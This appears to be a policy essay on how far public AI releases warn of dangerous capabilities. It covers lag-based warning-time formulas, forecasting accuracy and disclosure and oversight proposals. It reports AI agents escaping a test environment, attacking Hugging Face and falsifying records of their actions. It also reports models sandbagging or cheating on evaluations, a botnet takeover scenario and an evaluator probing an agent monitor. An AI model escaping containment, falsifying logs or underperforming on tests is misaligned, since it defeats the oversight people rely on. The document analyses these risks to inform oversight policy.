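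Hugging Face detected the intruder and disclosed the attack before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to sell. No product launch would have shown the public what that prototype could do, although the attack also gave some evidence about Sol, which took part and was on the market.

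The public learned of the attack within about a week of its height, and of OpenAI's part in it ten days after. That is much sooner than it usually hears about an unreleased model, but earlier signs had stayed inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Outsiders therefore learned of this kind of behaviour almost two months after OpenAI's staff did.

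In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) treated the incident as a warning to the whole industry. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no worse in its aims, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the July disclosure gave outsiders roughly 8 to 14 months' notice.

That is a lot of warning, but it depended on luck, because the agents attacked an organisation that noticed them and was willing to say so publicly. The agents had also researched how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. More capable agents might falsify records well enough to hide an attack. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last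 one we get".

### Calculating the warning time

The effect of a release lag depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose a single number, such as the Epoch index, measures a model's capability. Let w be the level at which outsiders would recognise that danger is coming, and d the level at which a model is dangerous. The developer's best model improves by g points a month, and the release lag is L months.

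If the developer's best model reaches w today, it will reach d in (d − w)/g months. Outsiders will first be able to use a model at level w after L months. The time left to them is therefore

warning time = (d − w)/g − L

Suppose d is 12 points above w, which is 1.5 times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table gives the result for several rates of progress. Its last column covers harms that can't happen until the public has the dangerous model.

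| Progress, g (points a month) | Release lag, L (months) | Warning time if the danger starts inside the company | Warning time if it needs a public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 3 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 3 | 6 | −2 months | 4 months |

In the bottom row, the dangerous model exists two months before outsiders can use the model that would have warned them. In the last column, the lag L delays the warning and the danger equally, so it cancels and leaves (d − w)/g. A wave of fraud by ordinary customers would belong in that column. A model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, or one that a company uses to automate its own research, belongs in the column before it.

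Some misuse may require an open-weight model because the developer of a closed model would detect and block it. Open models have recently been about four months behind the best closed models on sale, which adds about that much to the last column. Commercial releases can therefore give useful warning of this kind of misuse even when progress is fast.

In the formula, the lag hides g × L points of progress. A three-month lag hides 3 points if models gain 1 point a month and 9 points if they gain 3. When progress speeds up, the public falls further behind in ability even if companies release models as promptly as they do now. When the hidden progress exceeds d − w, products give no warning. At 2 points a month, a 12-point margin disappears once the lag reaches six months, which is shorter than the usual estimate of GPT-4's lag.

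An early announcement can restore some of the lost warning time. If a company publishes test results one month after it starts using a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, L is 1 instead of 3. At 3 points a month, the warning then rises from one month to three. Infrequent releases shorten the warning. If a company releases a model every three months, its next launch will come, on average, a month and a half after it could have released a model at level w. At 2 points a month with a three-month lag, that delay would halve the warning.

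The formula's result depends on w and d, which are the hardest inputs to know. Even a developer may struggle to tell how close its models are to a dangerous level. Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its safety argument. If an ability did change that way, a steady g on a general index would give a false sense of how much time was left.

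The formula also assumes that g stays constant. If progress instead starts at 2 points a month and its pace doubles every six months, the developer gains 12 points in about 4.6 months rather than six. With a three-month lag, the warning falls from three months to about 1.6.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. He can see evidence that outsiders can't, but he made the claim while arguing that the whole industry should slow down.

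Measurements partly support him. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year and that the length of task models can finish was doubling faster than before. On the Epoch index, however, GPT-6 Astra arrived about when the old pace implied. The index may be too general to show the change, or the lag before release may have hidden it, since a speed-up that began inside the companies in the summer might not reach their products until the end of the year.

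Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) directly measured one part of research, scientific judgement, separately from coding skill. AI models and 24 recruited experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

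That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting the trend back ten months implies that a model at the start of the period needed roughly four times as much computing power as the best expert. Eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing good experiments on a well-defined problem is easier than deciding which problems a company should work on. But most people had expected judgement about which experiments to run to be among the last things AI would learn, and AI went from clearly worse at it than the best experts to clearly better in less than a year.

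The effect has been smaller across Anthropic as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its main software. This sped up Anthropic's research significantly, but the company didn't believe AI had made it twice as fast.

Both can be true because writing code is only part of research. Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and AI makes that part instant. The other 60 per cent takes as long as before, so research becomes only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). Any further speed-up has to come from the remaining experiments, meetings and decisions.

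### Bottlenecks

Economists have a standard way of describing how much the slow parts of a job hold back the fast ones. Tom Davidson used it in his 2023 model of takeoff, which Astral Codex Ten explains at length. If AI can do half of the work in a research project and the other half depends on people or machinery, the speed of the whole could be

speed = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here A is the speed of the AI half, H is the speed of the other half, and both start at 1. ρ describes how easily progress on one half can make up for slow progress on the other, and the more negative it is, the worse the bottleneck. Davidson took −0.5 from the most similar cases he could find in economics. With that value, making the AI half 100 times as fast makes the whole project 3.3 times as fast, and making it infinitely fast makes the whole project only 4 times as fast.

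The limit rises quickly as AI takes over more of the work. If only a tenth of the work still depended on people and machinery, the same formula would allow research to run up to 100 times as fast. Bottlenecks may therefore slow progress a lot until AI can do nearly all the work, and much less after that. A modest speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 is evidence of bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that they will last once AI can do most of the remaining work.

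Davidson gave an example of how much AI labour might become available. He imagined training a human-level AI with 10³² operations over four months, which would require computers that perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. If each copy of the finished AI needed 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of those computers could run 100 million copies. He assumed that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take about 4 million researcher-years. Divided among 100 million copies, that work would take about two weeks, but Davidson allowed about a month.

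In practice, researchers duplicate work and wait for one another's results, so each extra researcher adds less than the last, whereas simple division assumes they all add the same amount. If progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, Davidson's 100 million copies, which are 5,000 times as many as the 20,000 human researchers he started from, would make progress only about 71 times as fast. The first doubling would then take nearly three years. The example therefore gives either an explosion or fairly ordinary progress, depending on how quickly the benefit of adding researchers shrinks, which nobody has measured for AI workers.

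Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to all of them, and he expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after that. He thought AI able to do every job would need between ten and a billion times as much effective computing power as AI able to do 20 per cent, most likely about ten thousand times. ("Effective" means that better software counts as extra computing power.) Astral Codex Ten found that changing most of the settings in Davidson's model moved the date of the explosion but did not eliminate it, although a preset labelled "conservative" did.

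His dates already look much too late. He expected AI to take over a large part of AI research around 2040, but the companies were well on the way to that in 2026. His estimate that superintelligence would follow human-level AI by 1 to 12 months is more useful here. If it is right, a seven-month release lag like GPT-4's would hide all of the fastest transition and more than half of the slowest.

Computing power may be the most important bottleneck, because a company can copy its AI researchers but has to wait for chips and for long training runs to finish. The *TasteVal* result matters here because a model that learns as much from one experiment as people learn from two gets more research out of the same chips. It can't shorten a three-month training run, but it can reduce the number of uninformative runs.

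People are also a bottleneck, because OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks. The closest thing to a public measure of how much of this bottleneck remains at Anthropic is CoBench. Model 2 was still 22 points below the score the company associates with replacing its technical staff. Anthropic's customers can't run CoBench or use Model 2.

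## Whether people read released systems correctly

Customers can't use Model 2, but they can test the models that Anthropic sells. Testing them well is harder than it looks because what a model can do depends heavily on the instructions and tools it is given, and the first people to try a new model rarely know which ones work best.

### What people find after release

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave multi-step arithmetic problems to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling. It got 17.7 per cent right, and 78.7 per cent when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step". On a harder set of school problems, the same sentence raised its score from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. Customers already had access to this ability, but most had no reason to suspect it existed.

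Tools can make an even bigger difference. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. When researchers only pasted files that looked relevant into GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, it fixed 1.3 per cent of the bugs. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues gave the same model commands for searching, editing and running code, and it fixed 12.5 per cent.

Tom Davidson and three colleagues reviewed many such techniques in 2023 and expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Those that involved further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run. Developers were then increasing training computation roughly four- or fivefold each year, so one good technique could be worth about a year's growth.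 The gains don't simply multiply, though, because each technique helps with different tasks.

Forecasting is a more recent example. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), and AI systems held five of the top ten places in a large public tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such a system. Both the underlying models and the software around them had improved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system, built on language models, that matched superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and clearly beat OpenAI's o3.

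Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these systems usually guide an ordinary commercial model through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to create helpers. One estimate puts them nine months ahead of the model alone. If that is right, someone with the best software in July 2026 could do what ordinary customers could not do until spring 2027.

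A released model can therefore give more warning than its first users notice. A specialist who works hard on this year's product may see part of what next year's will do, but a criminal can do the same. Officials who judge by ordinary use could be nine months behind both of them, which would use up the warning time in even the slowest of the earlier examples.

### When the product differs from the original

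In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the version released the following April, and it solved about 10 per cent. OpenAI had tuned that version for speed and everyday use. It may also have allowed the earlier version more computation per question, and the two tests used somewhat different problems, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap came from the model. But a customer who tried the released version would have underestimated what OpenAI had achieved four months earlier.

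Companies create other differences deliberately. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes hacking requests to an older model, and a developer may sell only a distilled version of its best model. One researcher told Field and colleagues that keeping the strongest systems internal was a big risk factor "because there's just less information". A product can also look better than the model behind it. An office worker may be more impressed by a product trained to make slides than by a research model without that training that could prove new theorems.

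Testing can mislead people even when they have the right model. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and sometimes score below their ability. A model that could solve 80 per cent of a test but deliberately fails half of those questions scores 40 per cent, the same as a weaker model that answers every question it can. Cheating inflates scores, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming can train it further on the task, which often brings out the missing ability, but customers of a closed model can rarely do this thoroughly.

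### The Olympiad forecasts

Forecasts are a good test of how well people read the evidence, because forecasters commit themselves before anyone knows the answer. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement they could express in numbers, the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put it below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16 per cent.

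OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that AI had reached the gold-medal standard. A week earlier, a prediction market had put the odds of this near even. Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. That forecast did better, because both companies' systems failed to solve the hardest problem of 2025, the sixth.

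The gold result modestly favours Yudkowsky. He had given it a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano thought a smaller adjustment would be reasonable, since neither of them had considered the question very carefully and he had never worked in the field. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, which matters more for judging whether there was warning.

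Professional forecasters did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three on language-model test scores, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

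The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

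### Whether the errors ran one way

Later forecasts allow a broader check. In 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues began asking 339 experts for regular forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the expert panel's views that spring. In October, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

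| What people forecast | Median forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues; Todd |
| FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking) score by end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) score by end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
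| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 | Todd |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Epoch AI |

Most errors about what AI could do were underestimates. The errors were largest in the longest-range forecasts and among the groups that followed AI least closely. The enthusiasts whom Epoch AI scored predicted the results of several tests almost correctly a year ahead. Todd found that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

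Todd admits to a mistake that helps explain the pattern. Early scores on a test often grow by a constant multiple, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will underestimate later progress by a wide margin. Todd had forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025.

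Company leaders tended to err the other way, expecting advances too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, September 2026) listed five famous predictions whose deadlines had passed. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's about the end of radiology as a career. Five hand-picked predictions are a poor sample, but they help explain why people discount such statements. Todd thinks people discounted them too much. He found that events company leaders promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

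### Misreading the mathematics

The worst errors concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

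Some people relied on a better sign than released products. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave AI a 40 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, about twice the median of both experts and superforecasters. His main reason was a remark by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Hassabis was off by only a few months, although another company solved one first. His remark concerned work inside DeepMind that nobody could have learned about by using its products.

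Mayland gave a 2 per cent chance for 2027, because the institute doesn't recognise a solution until at least two years after publication. That forecast will probably score well, but anyone who took it as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

Even very recent evidence didn't help most people. In August 2026, after an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related question, Howlett wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This may have been right about the mathematics, since Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with a different result, which OpenAI announced in October. But it was a poor guide to the pace of AI. A reader who had asked how quickly models were learning to do new mathematics, rather than whether this method would lead to a proof, would have been less surprised 100 days later.

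Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that as recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, because people don't revise them every week. After the announcement, market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50 within a week. Mowshowitz considered the earlier odds too low and the rise an overreaction.

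### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that better evidence wouldn't be enough, because people also need permission to take it seriously. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

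The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. If each student had acted independently, at least one would have raised the alarm in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³), but this happened in only three of the eight. The students looked calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all appeared unconcerned to one another.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. This works even though the alarm is often false and may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but never the equivalent of a fire alarm. Whenever a machine did something impressive, sceptics could reply that the task had turned out to be easier than people thought. They would sometimes be right, as with Deep Blue, whose victory in 1997 showed that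 a computer could play superb chess without general intelligence.

He also argued that experts can't give warning, because a technology seems distant to them until they personally see how to build it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction. Three years later his team predicted almost exactly which layer of their uranium pile would make the reaction self-sustaining. By then Fermi could see the pile and its readings, but other physicists couldn't, and many presumably still held something like his old opinion.

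A reader's comment under the essay illustrates part of the argument with a 20-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls however many you have already made, and that estimate is still correct just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if AGI depends on a missing idea that could occur to someone at any time, even perfect forecasters' estimates of the time remaining will not shrink as it approaches. The comparison fits abilities that improve step by step much less well. The length of tasks that AI can complete, for example, has grown fairly steadily, so anyone who follows it can see a given level approaching.

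Other readers looked for ways to create an alarm. One pointed out that people leave when an alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing a somewhat arbitrary advance and training people to respond to it. Another proposed asking researchers in advance what would alarm them. Christiano did something similar before the Olympiad, writing that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to decide later that the task was easy.

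### Noticing, agreeing and acting

A product can make people notice AI, as ChatGPT did. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for AGI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023. Nearly all of that change came after 2022. The review does not settle whether the researchers had learned something, because experts have long tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, and 2047 was 24 years away.

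However, the public noticed much of ChatGPT's ability only when it became free and easy to use, although programmers could already buy access to it. A dangerous ability that only specialists can bring out of a model may never attract public attention this way.

Opinion has moved more slowly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points, the superforecasters' by 0.39 and the public's by only 0.07, although products that anyone could buy improved very rapidly over those nine months.

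People agree even less often on what a sign means. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that it was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared it to a company announcing a huge stock of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet suitable for bombs but comes from a process that might enrich it further. Proofs are easy to check, so he expected the same methods to work on anything else that can be tested, including AI research. A sceptic can reply that models still do badly at important parts of research that have no answer key, such as designing useful evaluations. People can therefore dispute even a sign they chose beforehand, as Yudkowsky predicted in his fire-alarm essay.

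Governments have nevertheless acted without waiting for everyone to agree. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, and Britain held an international summit and founded the institute that became AISI. This counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's argument, that nobody can respond until concern is universally acceptable. But such responses may not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, well before Mythos Preview or Astra existed.

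People can also notice a danger, agree that it is serious and still do too little. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave the example of Covid-19. It had everyone's attention, but he complained that rich countries weren't rushing to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He warned Christiano against imagining that a dramatic event would suddenly make other people respond as the two of them would. The low public concern in Epoch AI's survey supports him. At the end of 2025 only about one American in 160 named computers or technological change as the country's biggest problem, less than a third of what forecasters had expected.

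The response in the second half of 2026 was stronger, at least within the industry. OpenAI paused its frontier training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 people had reacted to a chatbot they could try themselves, but this time the main causes of alarm were an accident involving a research prototype and mathematics done by models that nobody outside the companies could use.

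## Ways to get early warning without relying on product releases

Product releases are already becoming less dependable as warnings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. During the pause, Anthropic's customers can't use new products to judge how far its models have advanced.

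Several arrangements could provide similar information from the companies without a product launch. None helps if the technology has no weaker version to examine, but each can repair or replace a later step in getting from that version to a warning.

| Arrangement | Who learns first | How soon | Step it repairs or replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before internal use | The developer or a government tester | Days after training | What performance shows |
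| Regular disclosure | Regulators, and the public in outline | Up to 90 days after a change | Release |
| Embedded evaluators | A few outside specialists | Days or weeks after training | Release and correct reading |
| Incident reports | Regulators | Days after something goes wrong | Release |
| Employees who speak out | Regulators or reporters | At any time | Release |
| Waiting periods | Nobody, without disclosure as well | No effect | Time to act |

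### Testing before staff use a model

A test just before release may come too late. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that an AI that had already taken over a company's research would be in a very strong position by then. Delaying releases while internal use continues can also leave a large gap between the models the company uses and those available to the public.

Testing before internal use can be quick. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before staff began using it widely. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the details quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, companies would assess the risks whenever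 they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would run their own tests, and the government could block internal use as well as sales.

A government tester could learn a model's capabilities within days of its completion and examine it without the filters that hide some of its skills from customers. But if only the company sees the results, outsiders gain no warning time.

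Test results can also go out of date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January, then keeps training and connecting to new tools through February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed important enough to require another test. Staff may also use a version that complies with any request, and let it change code or launch training runs. Testers would need to examine that version with the same permissions.

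Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He thinks disputes about what test results mean are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but he would still rather have the government make these decisions than the companies.

### Regular disclosure

An April 2026 proposal by Charnock and colleagues covers any model that does what they call privileged work, such as AI research, training other models or testing them. This includes models that customers can also use, so a company couldn't avoid reporting on a model by selling it.

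They want companies to answer questions about what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. For example, a company would report its models' scores on tests of AI research and whether the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It would also report how much of the computing it uses to run AI internally goes to these models.

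Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they give priority to four questions:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards does it use?
4. What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Answers to the second question would give outsiders much of the information they would have gotten from a release. Answers to the fourth would give a rough idea of how close AI research is to running without people, which customers can't observe. But the short list leaves out test scores and computing shares, which outsiders could plot over time. Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing a sudden shift of computing power to internal use could push rivals to speed up. They suggest sharing such details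 in confidence with regulators or trusted outsiders.

Companies would report after every significant change and at least every 90 days. A separate report would work better than a section in the document that accompanies a new product, because it would still appear if the company stopped releasing products.

Quarterly reports alone would be slow. A model that arrived at a random point in the quarter would appear in a report 45 days later on average, and one that arrived just after a report would appear 90 days later, which is as long as a three-month release lag. The scheme therefore depends on companies reporting significant changes promptly. Under one proposal, they would have to report any change that invalidated their last published case for the model's safety, but they would still have to recognise such a change.

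Readers can also misunderstand an accurate report. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average, yet in August the company did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Someone who saw only the productivity figure could badly overestimate how fast AI was advancing.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. This safeguard is weak for a model that nobody outside the company can use, because a false statement about it might never be discovered.

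### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei wrote in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026) quotes this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as his reason for wanting outside evaluators inside companies. These evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could check the company's claims and notice what it had left out.

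Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei says the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* recommends similar steps across the industry. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, which reported in November that help from AI had nearly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving. Customers could not have measured this speedup themselves.

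Evaluators can also test safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. They also mention a project in which METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of using them. Comparisons between companies are especially useful because a jump at one could indicate what its rivals will soon achieve.

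Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it arrives. AI evaluators, by contrast, mostly depend on companies' consent, so a company could end their access just when its models became most worrying. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory.

A small group of evaluators will miss things that a larger number of outside researchers would find. Because GPT-3 was available to many outside researchers, some of them discovered that adding one sentence to the prompt greatly improved its arithmetic. A small team might not have thought of trying this. *Model access for third parties* ranks the ways outside researchers could lose access, and lists companies not releasing their best models as the most serious, followed by companies delaying release. Embedded evaluators can only partly replace these researchers, and their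 findings warn the public only if the evaluators are allowed to publish them.

### Incidents and employees

Incident reports give people outside the company evidence of what a model has done. California's law requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York will allow 72 hours. Reports there must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

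The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have qualified on that ground.

OpenAI saw models escape their test environment in late May. If such a near miss had been reportable, a 72-hour rule would have required a report to officials by early June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face peaked. California's 15-day limit would have required one by mid-June.

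The public might not have seen either report, because both states exempt them from public records laws. California officials may share their reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a system that financial regulators already use. Amodei would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. He also welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

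A dangerous ability may exist for months before it causes an incident, and employees may be the first to notice it. They can warn outsiders even when the company would rather not. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers there must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's law.

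The California protection is fairly narrow. A researcher who sees an unexpected leap in a training run may not have a job the law covers, and a leap in ability may not look like a safety violation. Employees who do speak may lack permission to share test results. Those who told Mills about "far more powerful" models gave the public a reason to investigate but didn't provide a measurement to extrapolate from.

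### What the law requires for unreleased models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both explicitly cover internal use. The EU AI Act is less clear on this point. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third American state with a frontier AI law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
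|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in September 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Commission gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 |
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential risk summary every three months | Confidential risk summary every three months | Mainly a high-level description of safety procedures |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
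| Checking what companies report | No independent mechanism | No independent mechanism | Commission can request information and investigate |

Both states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that California's frameworks must describe how companies protect unreleased models from cyber attacks. The quarterly summaries go only to the state. Companies have to publish a report on a model only when they release it.

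Regulators therefore receive a company's conclusions about internal risk, but not necessarily the test results behind them. Kwon and Casper also point out that companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". The company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose between reports.

New York will at least have a list of companies to watch, though the list won't show officials what models each one has. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on November 17.

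New York also defines a large developer as one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and stay below that limit, as Safe Superintelligence's original plan might have allowed. It would have to report critical incidents but not send quarterly summaries on internal use, so the law would not require regular reports from a company that also gives no warning through products.

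The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls its application to internal use an open question. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which could include a model that helps staff with their work. But it excludes systems built and used only for scientific research, as well as some research and testing before a system enters service.

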